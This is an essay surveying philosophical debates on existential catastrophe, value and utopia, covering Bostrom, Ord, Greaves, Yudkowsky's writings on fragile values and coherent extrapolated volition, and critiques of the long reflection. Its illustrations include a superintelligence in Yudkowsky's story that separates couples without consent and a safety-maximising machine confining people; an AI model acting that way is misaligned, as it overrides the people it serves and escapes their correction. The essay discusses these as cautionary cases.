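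From this Bostrom derives a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In 2002 he described maxipok as a kind of satisficing rule, one that looks for something good enough instead of the best. He contrasts it with maximin, which tells us to choose the action with the best worst case. Because we can never remove every risk of extinction, the worst case is always that we are about to die. Maximin would therefore have us act as if extinction were imminent and enjoy ourselves now.

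Maxipok sets a minimum standard for the future but no goal beyond it. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Plan A gives us a 90% chance of surviving to a future worth 30, and Plan B gives us an 88% chance of surviving to a future worth 80. If a future worth 30 counts as OK, Plan A is the better choice under maxipok, even though its expected value is 27 and Plan B's is about 70.

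A defender of maxipok could reply that a future worth 30 is not OK. If 30 out of 100 is only "a small part" of the possible value, and nobody can improve it later, that future is a flawed realisation. Plan A then has no chance of an OK outcome, and maxipok favours Plan B. Bostrom never says how small a small part is, so the rule can support either plan depending on where we set the threshold for an OK outcome. If we set it high enough, maxipok becomes a rule for aiming at very good futures, and we would need to know which futures those are.

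The position of the floor would matter much less if almost every future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) call a version of this assumption "Dichotomy" and argue that maxipok depends on it. They reject Dichotomy because they think people this century could lock in values, institutions or distributions of power that make the future substantially better or worse without changing whether it counts as a catastrophe. MacAskill's 2025 essays on better futures imply the same criticism.

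When a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's *Against Maxipok* appeared on the EA Forum, one commenter replied that they had picked an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy, which Bostrom probably would not have accepted either. The commenter found it more plausible that most lock-ins away from the best futures would lose us over 90% of the value we could have had. If so, most of the lock-ins that worry MacAskill and Assadi would themselves be existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be a priority under maxipok. The two sides disagree partly about what the future is likely to contain and partly about how much value must be lost for something to count as an existential catastrophe.

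### Keeping our options open

To explain why he names no target, Bostrom imagines that a perfectly reliable genie offers to grant humanity any wish for its future, and that everyone agrees on one. We would still face a serious existential risk, he argues, because the future we chose might be dismally flawed even though it had looked like the best one available.

He argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and may not even be able to imagine the best things humanity could achieve. If so, it is very useful to preserve, and better still to improve, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. The best way to do this is probably to make sure that there will be a later humanity with great power and the wisdom to use it well. An existential catastrophe would prevent that, so he concludes that we should avoid existential catastrophes whatever turns out to be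 valuable.

He wants this later humanity to know much more than we do, have better judgement, and be much better at solving problems that need worldwide cooperation. It would also have far more technology and physical resources. Its values would not have become corrupted, and ideally they would have improved.

The order in which we gain these things may matter. If someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction before the world has learned to cooperate, more technology will only make us less safe. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could save fuel by hovering, but it would eventually fall, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. He thinks our present condition is also transitional, so trying to stay as we are could be a mistake.

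This argument avoids much of Popper's objection to utopias, because Bostrom wants the goal to stay open. He even allows that a wise humanity might decide, after long deliberation, that a quick end would be better than carrying on.

But it is hard to say when values have become "corrupted" without some idea of which values are good. If the World State's scientists had asked people whether conditioning had corrupted or improved their values, nearly everyone would have said it had improved them. One could answer that conditioning babies is an unreliable way to find out what is valuable, and that people who can argue freely and learn from their mistakes are more likely to get it right. This answer is plausible and rules out the World State without assuming much about what makes a life go well. But it still involves a claim about how people ought to form their values, which a society that believes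 its scripture is infallible would dispute.

The argument also gives less support for survival to someone who thinks that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, because a powerful humanity could cause suffering on a scale that would be impossible if we died out. Whether the option is worth keeping depends on how likely our descendants are to use it wisely. Bostrom hopes they will, but he cannot guarantee it.

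### *Letter from Utopia*

Bostrom (2008) did offer a positive picture in *Letter from Utopia*, a short piece of fiction in the voice of a possible future self who wants the reader to bring it into existence. This self asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life, when they wondered why things couldn't always be like that. It says its own life is as far beyond that moment as the sun is beyond the word "sun" written in yellow ink.

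To get there, people must make three transformations. They must secure life by curing disease and ageing, and eventually by moving their minds out of their bodies into something more durable. Any death before the end of the universe is premature if the life is a good one. They must expand cognition, because we may be unable to perceive whole kinds of value, just as a species without hearing could not know about music. And they must elevate well-being by removing suffering and making new kinds of enjoyment possible, so that pleasure is abundant even in everyday life.

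The letter's account of well-being is closer to an objective list than to hedonism. It praises pleasure extravagantly, but it also treats a larger mind as both an end and a means. That is the clearest difference from the World State, which stunted minds on purpose. The letter also warns that "fools will build fools' paradises" and advises us not to redesign our emotions until we are wise enough to do it properly.

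The letter tells us much less about the flourishing of a society. Its narrator offers no blueprint, declines to give political advice, and says that Utopia is not a form of social organisation. The narrator describes society as a tapestry that nobody ever finishes, but doesn't explain who owns things, who makes decisions or what happens to someone who wants to leave. More's traveller could have answered all of these questions. Leaving them out protects Bostrom from the kind of mistakes that now embarrass readers of More, but it also means the letter can't help someone choose between two constitutions.

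It is also hard to know how much to trust the letter's writer. Lenina Crowne could honestly write to us that everyone is happy now and that we should hurry up and create her world. The letter's writer is supposed to be much wiser than Lenina, which would be a good reason to believe it, but we have only its own word for its wisdom, and someone in a fools' paradise might send us much the same letter.

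### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, later found a problem with the word "permanent" in his definition. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) starts with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. It then imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. After thousands of years, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. By the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, but the regime did most of the damage when it took power. Bostrom's definition works better here, since the takeover permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

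In their second example, a similar regime takes over, but there is a slight chance that humanity will escape. They argue that this takeover should also count as an existential catastrophe, because we have the same reasons to prevent it. But if people escape and recover, the loss wasn't permanent, so on Bostrom's definition there was no existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

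Invented numbers can illustrate the second example. Before the regime takes over, the expected value of the future is 100. Life under the regime is worth 0 in the long run, but there is a 5% chance of escape, which would restore a future worth 100. The expected value after the takeover is therefore 5% of 100, or 5.

| Event | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
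| The regime takes over | 100 | 5 | −95 |
| Then humanity escapes | 5 | 100 | +95 |
| Or the last chance of escape disappears | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The takeover is an existential catastrophe whatever happens next, because it destroys 95% of the expected value. Losing the last chance of escape would be a second existential catastrophe, because it would destroy all of the remaining 5%.

If humanity escapes instead, the expected value becomes twenty times as large. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event like this, after which there is much more expected value than before, an "existential eucatastrophe". They call the chance of one "existential hope", just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

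Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the Earth has probably had at least one existential eucatastrophe, when life began. The appearance of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been others, if they were not bound to happen. Failing to bring about such an event is a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because he compares what we achieve with the best we could have achieved. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to talk about events than about things that never happened. It would be strange, for example, to say that a planet where life could have begun but didn't had suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

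Increasing existential hope may not be a separate goal from reducing existential risk. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the same action can often do both. Suppose the future is worth 100 if the great powers sign a lasting peace treaty and 20 if they don't, and that the chance of a treaty is 50%. The expected value is 60. Signing would raise it by two-thirds and a final refusal would lower it by two-thirds, so a diplomat who makes the treaty more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. If the treaty were already 95% likely, the expected value would be 96. A refusal would still be a disaster, but signing would add only 4, too little to count as a eucatastrophe. Whether we see the diplomat as preventing a catastrophe or pursuing a eucatastrophe therefore depends largely on what we already expected.

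Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, raises a mathematical problem in his blog post *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*. If there is no limit to how valuable the future could be, its expected value may be infinite or undefined. For example, if there is a half chance of a future worth 2, a quarter chance of one worth 4, an eighth chance of one worth 8, and so on without end, each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If a regime halved all of these chances and put the remaining probability on a worthless future, the total would still be infinite, so we couldn't say that the regime had destroyed any fraction of the expected value.

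Sandberg suggests comparing the whole range of possible outcomes instead of their averages. The regime makes every good outcome less likely, so it is clearly bad even though the expected value has not changed. This method works well when one set of chances is worse at every level, but if an event makes the very best futures more likely and moderately good ones less likely, it can't show whether the event is bad.

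### Loss of value and loss of potential

Greaves compares the main ways of defining an existential catastrophe. Under one definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Helping a stranger across the road could then be an existential catastrophe, even though nobody could have known. It slightly changes the timing of her day, which can affect which children are born later, and a century afterwards one of their descendants might found a permanent dictatorship. Greaves doesn't think this odd result is a fatal objection, but it makes a definition based on expected value more attractive, because as far as anyone could tell, helping the stranger didn't make a dictatorship any more likely.

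Bostrom's definition refers to potential, and so does Ord's from 2020, which defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves considers three things the word could mean. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. Under that meaning, a dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing would not be an existential catastrophe, because the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover. Strictly speaking, hardly anything would be one, because even after extinction there is some tiny chance that random physical events will put humanity back together.

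Potential might instead mean how well we could expect things to go if humanity acted as well as possible. This definition fails because many of the disasters that worry people are disasters because humanity would not act well. For example, if everyone under a dictatorship acted as well as possible, the dictators would resign. The remaining possibility is that potential depends on both how good the good futures are and how likely they are. Potential is then the same as expected value, and Greaves thinks the term "expected value" is less confusing.

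In her own definition, she measures the lost fraction against immediate and painless extinction, so losing everything means ending up no better than if humanity had died out straight away. She suggests that a "large fraction" might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. If the chance of escape from the regime in the table were 30% instead of 5%, the takeover would reduce the expected value from 100 to 30, which would be a catastrophe by the 50% standard but not by the 90% one.

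Greaves also wants to separate catastrophes from bad news, so she considers only what an event would cause and ignores what it would reveal. A dictatorship might secretly use AI to make itself permanent while the public still has good reason to hope for a rebellion. If someone leaked the truth years later, everybody's estimate of how good the future will be would fall sharply, but the leak would do no damage because the dictatorship was already permanent.

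Finally, she thinks it may help to require the loss to be permanent. Without that condition, a sadist who created and tortured an astronomical number of people this century could cause an existential catastrophe even if everything returned to normal by 2200. She would exclude this case because it does not resemble the realistic dangers. Someone who shares the complaint in *Endgame Philosophy* will think a definition that excludes so much suffering is flawed.

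None of this settles what counts as value. Greaves notes that the only purely factual definitions mention only extinction, and they leave out too much. Even her use of extinction as a baseline assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Some people deny this because they give great weight to suffering or to the harm humans do to other animals.

Suppose the World State lifts its ban on new science, reaches technological maturity, and fills the galaxy with contented citizens whose conditioning nobody can ever undo. Even if they agreed on every fact and probability, a hedonist who had expected a less pleasant future would see a huge gain in expected value, and so an existential eucatastrophe, while an objective list theorist would see the permanent loss of nearly everything worth having. Bostrom's definition would not settle their argument, because they disagree about which developments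 are desirable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" refers to whatever we care about and want in the world, and the citizens of the World State already have everything they want.

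## 2004–2009: attempts to specify human values, and why omissions matter

If "value" means whatever we care about, someone planning a good future still has to find out what that is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to find out because he expected somebody to build a machine far more intelligent than any human. He thought it would pursue its goals so thoroughly that anything its programmers left out of those goals could vanish from the future.

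### Hundreds of drives

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues against giving such a machine a short list of moral principles. He thinks human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives. If a score for how much a person likes a situation were the sum of 245 parts, one for each drive, a programmer who copied the first ten perfectly would still have left out 235. The machine would ignore those whenever they conflicted with the ten. He mentions the story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people from pain and danger but disregard their liberty.

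He attributes this variety to natural selection, which favoured many different feelings, including curiosity, affection and anger at unfairness, because they helped our ancestors leave descendants. We now have these feelings whether or not they help us reproduce. For example, a couple who adopt a child love her for her own sake, although she carries none of their genes.

This is a good argument that people want many things, but it doesn't show that many things are good. A hedonist can accept all 245 drives and still say that satisfying them matters only for the pleasure it brings. Yudkowsky answers that any statement about what we should care about comes from a human brain, so we have nothing to consult except human judgement. Most people's judgement, even after reflection, seems to favour more than pleasure. This answer will not satisfy someone who thinks moral truths exist independently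 of what people believe.

### A mind without boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) makes a stronger claim about what happens when one of these values is missing. He says a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are inherited, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals", the standards we use to revise our morals. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to understand, but he thinks it will exist only if somebody who values it brings it about, and most possible minds would not. His usual example of such a mind is a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

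His best-known case is a mind much closer to ours. It has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can create and repeats it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

To see why, suppose the best experience is worth 100 and the second best is worth 99 (the numbers are invented). If repetition makes no difference, a thousand repetitions of the best are worth 100,000, and replacing any of them with something else lowers the total by at least 1. But if each repetition is worth half as much as the one before, having the best experience again is worth only 50, so it is better to move on to the second best, then the third, and so on. The two minds agree about how good every experience is the first time, but the one that doesn't discount repetition fills the universe with copies of the best experience, while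 the other fills it with many different experiences.

The repeated experience might be wonderful, such as the afternoon Agnes never had, when she hears children speaking the language from her dictionary. In this future, that afternoon would happen trillions of times and nothing else would ever happen. Most of us find the idea dismal, but it is hard to say who would be worse off. If each Agnes remembers nothing of the others, the last one enjoys her afternoon as much as the first did. A hedonist who accepts the total view might think no future could be better. The example persuades only people who think variety matters apart from how it feels, which is probably most people.

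*Value is Fragile* describes two other cases. In the first, a mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it had actually done either, and would in effect become its own experience machine. In the second, a machine without consciousness might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the second case is possible, but it is the most convincing of the three, because even a hedonist would agree that a future with nobody to enjoy it was worthless.

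Even a very intelligent mind would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had, so intelligence alone would not lead it to correct them. A paperclip maximiser that considered becoming interested in music would predict that this would lead to fewer paperclips, and decide against it.

Yudkowsky also argued that a mind could succeed without feeling boredom as humans do. Any sensible mind explores, as a newcomer to a town tries several restaurants before settling on one, but only for as long as it expects to find something better. Humans want some novelty even when they know the next restaurant will probably be worse. He gave a naturally evolved alien species a medium chance of sharing this trait, and a paperclip maximiser a low one. A mind without it could take a very long time to explore a whole universe, but the dull period that followed could last much longer than everything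 before it.

### How much one omission costs

"Almost nothing of worth" is still a strong conclusion, and *In Praise of Boredom*, which Yudkowsky had published eleven days earlier, is milder. In that post he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities and says that losing any one of them would lose "most of the expected value of the Future". He adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these qualities. This is hard to reconcile with the later post, because those aliens would have inherited nothing from us, yet their future would apparently be worth something.

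How much value is lost by leaving something out depends on how values combine. Suppose we score happiness and variety from 0 to 10. If we add the scores, a blissful future with no variety gets 10 out of 20, half of what was possible. If we multiply them, it gets 0 out of 100. Multiplicative models became important later, for instance in MacAskill's essays in *Better Futures* (2025). Yudkowsky's 2004 illustration adds the 245 drives together, so leaving one out might lose only that drive's share. The 2009 argument works only if at least some values act as multipliers. Consciousness plausibly does, since without it nobody could enjoy anything else. A future without jokes would be poorer, but it could plausibly still contain most of what we care about, so a sense of humour is probably not a multiplier. Yudkowsky says that only some omissions would be fatal.

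Even when the total value of a future is the sum of separate values, omitting one of them can do more damage than its share of the total suggests. A machine designed to promote safety but not liberty will confine people whenever that makes them slightly safer. It might confine everyone forever, and many people would consider that worse than a future with no people.

If small differences in values are so dangerous when a powerful mind acts on them, they should also be dangerous between people. A galaxy that a hedonist filled with "happiness machines", for instance, might look almost worthless to an objective list theorist. Keeping humans in control of the future would then not guarantee a good outcome, because a great deal would depend on which humans were in control. The danger is smaller if no single mind controls everything, since a mind that cannot get bored would waste only its own share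 of the galaxy. But dividing control may not protect what we value if the least playful minds keep outcompeting the rest, as in Bostrom's example of the hobbyists.

### Fun theory

People who want to avoid dangerous omissions need to work out what to include. In late 2008 and early 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts on what he called fun theory, which asks what would keep life worth living for people who might live for thousands or millions of years. He summarised the series in *31 Laws of Fun*, addressed to novelists and futurists. He thinks people wrongly judge a utopia by how they would feel on first hearing about it. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear of a heaven where nobody works, but he might be bored after two months there. Yudkowsky recommends imagining an ordinary day for someone who has lived in the utopia for a while.

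His first condition is challenge, because life could become too easy. Making a video game easier doesn't always make it better, so he would remove drudgery and leave hard work that is worth doing. Agnes would have been glad of a machine to sort her index cards. A machine that produced the whole dictionary would have spared her the physical strain, but it would also have taken away her life's achievement. The children, however, would have had their dictionary forty years sooner. Fun theory gives a reason to hesitate before using such a machine, but the children's interests may still be a good reason to use it.

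Novelty prevents endless repetition, but what counts as new depends on the person. Someone who quickly sees the pattern in a game will tire of it sooner. This is why Yudkowsky also wants people's abilities to grow. A mind that never changed might eventually run out of things that were new to it, whereas a more intelligent one could take up challenges it could not have understood before. Growth has to be gradual, because people need time to make sense of their old experiences with their new abilities.

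People also need agency, or control over their own lives, which they could lose if a benevolent machine arranged everything for them. Yudkowsky prefers stable rules that are the same for everybody to a superintelligence that adjusts each person's life. He would also keep vastly superior minds out of human affairs, since most people don't like being overshadowed.

He doesn't think more options always give people more control. Suppose a woman could take a supremely pleasant and addictive drug any day she liked, and each day the chance of her giving in was one in a million. Over ten thousand years, her chance of never giving in would be less than 3%. In Nozick's framework, an extra community is harmless because nobody has to join it, but over a very long life a right to refuse may not protect people much.

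The last main condition is other people. If machines met all our needs, we would have little reason to deal with one another. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a great loss, because other minds are among the most complicated things we encounter and we feel sympathy for them. Group size also matters. Our ancestors lived in bands of around 50, where many people could be the best at something and have a say in politics, but few can do either when they compete with billions.

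Fun theory probably suits some temperaments better than others. A monk who has said the same prayers for fifty years may not want rising levels of challenge, and it is hard to see why he should. The conditions can also conflict, since locking away the drug protects the woman's future choices by limiting her present ones. Yudkowsky leaves satisfying all of them at once "as an exercise to the reader". A hedonist will ask why we shouldn't remove boredom from human nature. Yudkowsky advises altering people's surroundings before altering their minds, because we are much less able to imagine the results of altering a mind.

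### A wish with something left out

A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* suggested listing only what a good world should exclude, since that list would presumably be shorter. Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) shows how this could go wrong. A programmer has built a superintelligence to make people happy and has given it more than a hundred prohibitions. A man called Stephen wakes up in a cell with an extraordinarily beautiful woman, and his wife, Helen, is gone. The machine explains that men and women are not well enough matched to make each other as happy as possible, so it has sent the men to Mars and the women to Venus and made new partners for them all.

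The programmer thought of many dangers but left out the value of the particular people we already love. The machine cares that Stephen has a loving partner, but not whether she is Helen, and it gave him no say in the matter. More intelligence would not have helped, because the machine already knows that people would have objected, but nobody programmed it to care. A rule against separating couples would have saved Stephen's marriage but left the machine free to take away his friends. The story itself seems to overlook this kind of loss, since Stephen never mentions any female friends or colleagues, though he has presumably lost them too.

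Some readers thought the world in the story sounded wonderful. A hedonist could agree if people's new happiness outweighed their grief. If everyone eventually came to prefer the new arrangement, those who think the old attachments mattered would have to call it a desired dystopia.

### Why a better future might frighten us

Stephen is horrified by what the machine has done, but Yudkowsky thinks a good future would also disgust and frighten us. *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin from the eighteenth century to the twenty-first. He would probably agree that life had improved, yet much of what he saw would disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky means that some of the things that disturbed us would be improvements, not that the utopia would have a dark secret.

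He tried to imagine such a world for a work of fiction by collecting ideas that he found offensive but could see some case for. In one, people keep science secret so that everyone can have the pleasure of discovering it. He values the free exchange of scientific knowledge, but after a while he began to wonder whether getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea. That could be moral learning, or it could be what happens to anyone who spends a long time with an idea. People born in the World State would find their own customs just as reasonable.

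Yudkowsky warns that shocking people doesn't make you right, and that very few discomforts come from things getting better. Suppose the world could change in 1,000 ways. Ten are great improvements, all of which would shock us, and 990 are losses, 900 of which would also shock us. If we learn that a change would shock us, the chance that it is a great improvement rises from 1% to about 1.1%. We learn more if it would not shock us, because that rules out a great improvement. If Yudkowsky is right, we should be suspicious of comfortable utopias, but discomfort gives us hardly any reason to trust a utopia.

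Even the example of Franklin is open to dispute. In the discussion under *31 Laws of Fun*, one reader asks how we know that our world is better than Franklin's, since his moral thinking may have been sounder than ours. Another answers that what would horrify him is either really bad, such as nuclear bombs, or the result of lifting old taboos, such as gay marriage. A third points out that the people who held those taboos probably thought of them as basic values. To settle this, we would need to know whether Franklin would change his mind if he understood the facts and heard the arguments, and whether he would be right to.

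### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed having a machine work out what people would want under better conditions, instead of giving it a list of values. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. In another sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. Humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" is what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, so far as our wishes would then agree.

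Knowing more would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes. Thinking faster would help someone building an elaborate contraption to reach a banana when a simpler one would work. The third condition applies if Fred wants to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. The machine should then follow the wishes of the Fred he wants to become. The fourth is needed because people form their views by living and arguing with others, so predicting what each would conclude in isolation would be misleading.

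The machine has to predict all this, and Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust its predictions. Spread is how unpredictable a person's wishes are, muddle is how much they contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. He gives our distant selves more power to prevent things than to require them. For example, if there is an 80% chance that they will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the predictions are too chaotic, the machine should stop or ask for help rather than guess.

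This would probably have saved Stephen's marriage, because the machine in the story already knew what people would have wanted. But it raises the question of whose wishes should count. Yudkowsky would include everyone alive. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers building such a machine who are cautious enough to fear they have made moral mistakes. He would advise them to include the whole world rather than rely on their present convictions, and he thinks they would advise him to do the same. Including everyone also gives people less reason to fight over the machine.

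It is less clear how to include an infant, whose mind may contain no wish to grow into an adult. Chimpanzees would have no vote at first, and whether they got one would depend on humanity's predicted wishes. Future generations would depend on our goodwill in the same way.

Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that only 20% of people would be kind. The other 80% would not vote to harm themselves, but they might accept a rule that let anyone create conscious beings and torture them. He still refuses to include a bill of rights, because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be mistakes, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. Instead, he considers appointing a tolerant person as a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

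The problem of shock arises again with a Last Judge, who might veto a good future because it looked appalling. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have prevented a better society if they had held a veto. But nothing would stop the 80% from passing their rule if there were no veto, so the judge would need a way to recognise a bad future other than being shocked by it.

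Idealising people is also difficult. We cannot find out what wisdom is by asking our wiser selves, because we would first have to know which selves were wiser. The machine has to start from people as they are and proceed step by step, and Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points might lead to different results. If it started from Lenina Crowne, it would have to work out what sort of person she wished to be, but the voices in her childhood dormitory had taught her what to wish for. Learning about her conditioning and reading Shakespeare might change her mind, or she might end up agreeing with Mond, who knows about both.

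People may still disagree after all this. Yudkowsky hopes for more agreement than we see now, partly because many disputes depend on factual mistakes. He also points out that the wishes of people who love everyone add up, while the wishes of people who hate each other cancel out. This might help with a war, but it doesn't explain how a hedonist and an objective list theorist, both equally kind and well informed, would agree on what to fill the galaxy with. If Berlin was right about conflicting values, they might never agree.

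Where predictions diverged, the machine would leave the options open and wait for people to decide. If it found no agreement at all, it would conclude that there was nothing humanity wanted in this sense. The programmers could then try another definition of wanting, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts, because someone who tries sixteen is looking for an answer he likes. These limits are sensible, but with them the procedure may give no positive goal for the questions we disagree about most.

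Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete two days after writing it. He had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a description of a nice place to live, and he now thought some of his rules about agreement belonged in the description. The remaining procedure is only a starting point, and could be replaced entirely if people are predicted to want something else. People would also have to accept a machine's prediction of conclusions they have not reached, whereas Ord's later idea of a long reflection would let them do the thinking themselves.

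## 2020–2023: Ord's open-ended potential, three kinds of dystopia, and the critics

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) makes the long reflection part of a larger plan for humanity. Ord, a founder of effective altruism, argues that our power to destroy ourselves has grown much faster than our wisdom, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He wants humanity to reach safety first and then decide what the future is for.

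### A definition that leaves the goal open

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Our potential depends on all the futures that are still possible for us, but Ord deliberately leaves open how it depends on them. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a billion contented years at today's level of technology would be a catastrophe. Under Ord's, they would be a catastrophe only if they fell far short of what we could have achieved, and whether they did is a question for moral philosophy.

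Under this definition, people can know that they should protect and maintain humanity's potential without knowing who will inherit it or what those people will value.

Ord says that losing our potential locks us into a bad set of futures. Extinction leaves no people, and an unrecoverable collapse leaves people without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives in a terrible form that has little or no value and that nobody can change.

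Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we might give rise to, as well as *Homo sapiens*. In a passage quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis, he explains that he focuses on human beings because they are the only creatures we know of who respond to moral reasons. He thinks other animals matter too, because part of the value of our future lies in what we do to them and for them.

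Convergence Analysis considered a broader definition, the destruction of the potential for value anywhere in the universe. But if intelligent aliens exist, or if another intelligent species could evolve on Earth after us, our extinction might leave most of that potential intact. Ord's definition would still count our extinction as an existential catastrophe, but oddly, that catastrophe might not be bad overall if the aliens made better use of our part of the universe than we would have.

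Humanity could also keep its potential and never use it. Suppose everyone is safe and free, and once a century they vote on whether to try for something better than a comfortable, mediocre existence. The proposal fails every time for a billion years. This is not an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, because nothing destroyed humanity's potential, but the future lost most of the value it could have had. Under the definition that Ord and Cotton-Barratt proposed in 2015, if some cultural change made all those votes certain to fail, that change was an existential catastrophe, because it destroyed a large fraction of the future's expected value.

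### Safety first, then reflection

Ord thinks humanity should reach existential security, then hold a long reflection, and then achieve its potential. Existential security is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, an EA Forum post that quotes Ord at length, explains that getting there involves dealing with the dangers of the next few decades, which Ord compares to fighting the latest fire, and building institutions that will stop fires from ever again posing a serious threat.

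A low risk isn't enough if it never falls. At 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is only about 5% of the time our species has already survived. If the risk instead falls by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the risks never total more than 10%, and the chance of surviving them all is about 90.5%. Ord thinks this may be easier than it sounds, because an institution built once can reduce the risk in many later centuries, and we may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

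The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that lasting security is possible. In *Against Longtermism* (2022), he argues that greater power will make disastrous mistakes easier, and that selfish groups will benefit from leaving caution to others. A group might profit for centuries from a technology with a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. Some readers replied that people spread across the galaxy would be very hard to wipe out, and Schwitzgebel agreed that this weakens his argument. Their reply doesn't help Ord much, however, because he wants to postpone the decision about settling the galaxy until after the reflection.

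During the long reflection, people would work out what is valuable before doing anything they couldn't undo. Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, quotes several proposals for how long it should last. Ord suggests centuries or more, and others have suggested tens of thousands of years or even a million. MacAskill, who helped popularise the idea, imagined ten billion people debating the question for 10,000 years.

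By waiting, we would lose little of the universe we could reach. Galaxies move beyond our reach every year as the universe expands, but *The Precipice* puts the yearly loss at only about one part in five billion. Over 10,000 years, we would lose about 0.0002%.

But the reflection would demand a lot of people, who would have to keep existential risk close to zero throughout, hold off on settling other star systems, and remain free to argue and change their minds. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill adds that the world should keep a variety of cultures and allow fairly free migration, since people's choices about where to live are some evidence of which societies are better. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, and he suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. Those rules could conflict with free migration, because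 if migrants all wanted to live in the best country, it might have to turn them away.

### Could a long reflection work?

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, thinks Ord has put the steps in an impossible order. To remove the danger of nuclear war, the world might need a global government, or a single country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The decision to create either would be one of the most important in history, and people are supposed to leave such decisions until they have reflected. MacAskill also suggests that the people reflecting might have enhanced their own intelligence, but whether to alter human nature is one of the main questions they would need to consider.

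We could try to reach safety through steps that later generations can undo. Countries might, for example, create a nuclear authority that expires after fifty years unless they renew it. But nobody can be sure that an authority with a monopoly on nuclear weapons would agree to expire. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection* page, critics have concluded more generally that reducing risk and keeping options open will always conflict to some extent, so it makes little sense to finish one before starting the other. This seems right. It undermines Ord's sequence, but people can still follow the advice behind it by counting every option they close off as a downside of becoming safer.

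Stocker also doubts that a long reflection would last. The first group to settle the galaxy might gain an enormous prize, and the more likely it is that somebody will go, the less anyone gains by waiting. If each of 1,000 groups had a one in a million chance of launching a mission in any given year, the chance that none would launch in 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. He also questions, as Popper would have, whether it is moral to ask some 500 generations to forgo the benefits of new technology for descendants more remote from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids.

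Stocker thinks the best counter-argument is that the reflection might be short. He cites an estimate that all the people who have ever lived have performed about 10<sup>36</sup> mental operations in total, whereas a computer the size of a planet could perform 10<sup>42</sup> every second. With the right program, such a computer might finish the reflection within days, before anyone had much reason to defect. But people would have to build it first, and Stocker points out that they could make a disastrous mistake in the meantime. They would also have to trust conclusions they had not reached themselves, a problem that Yudkowsky's proposal also had.

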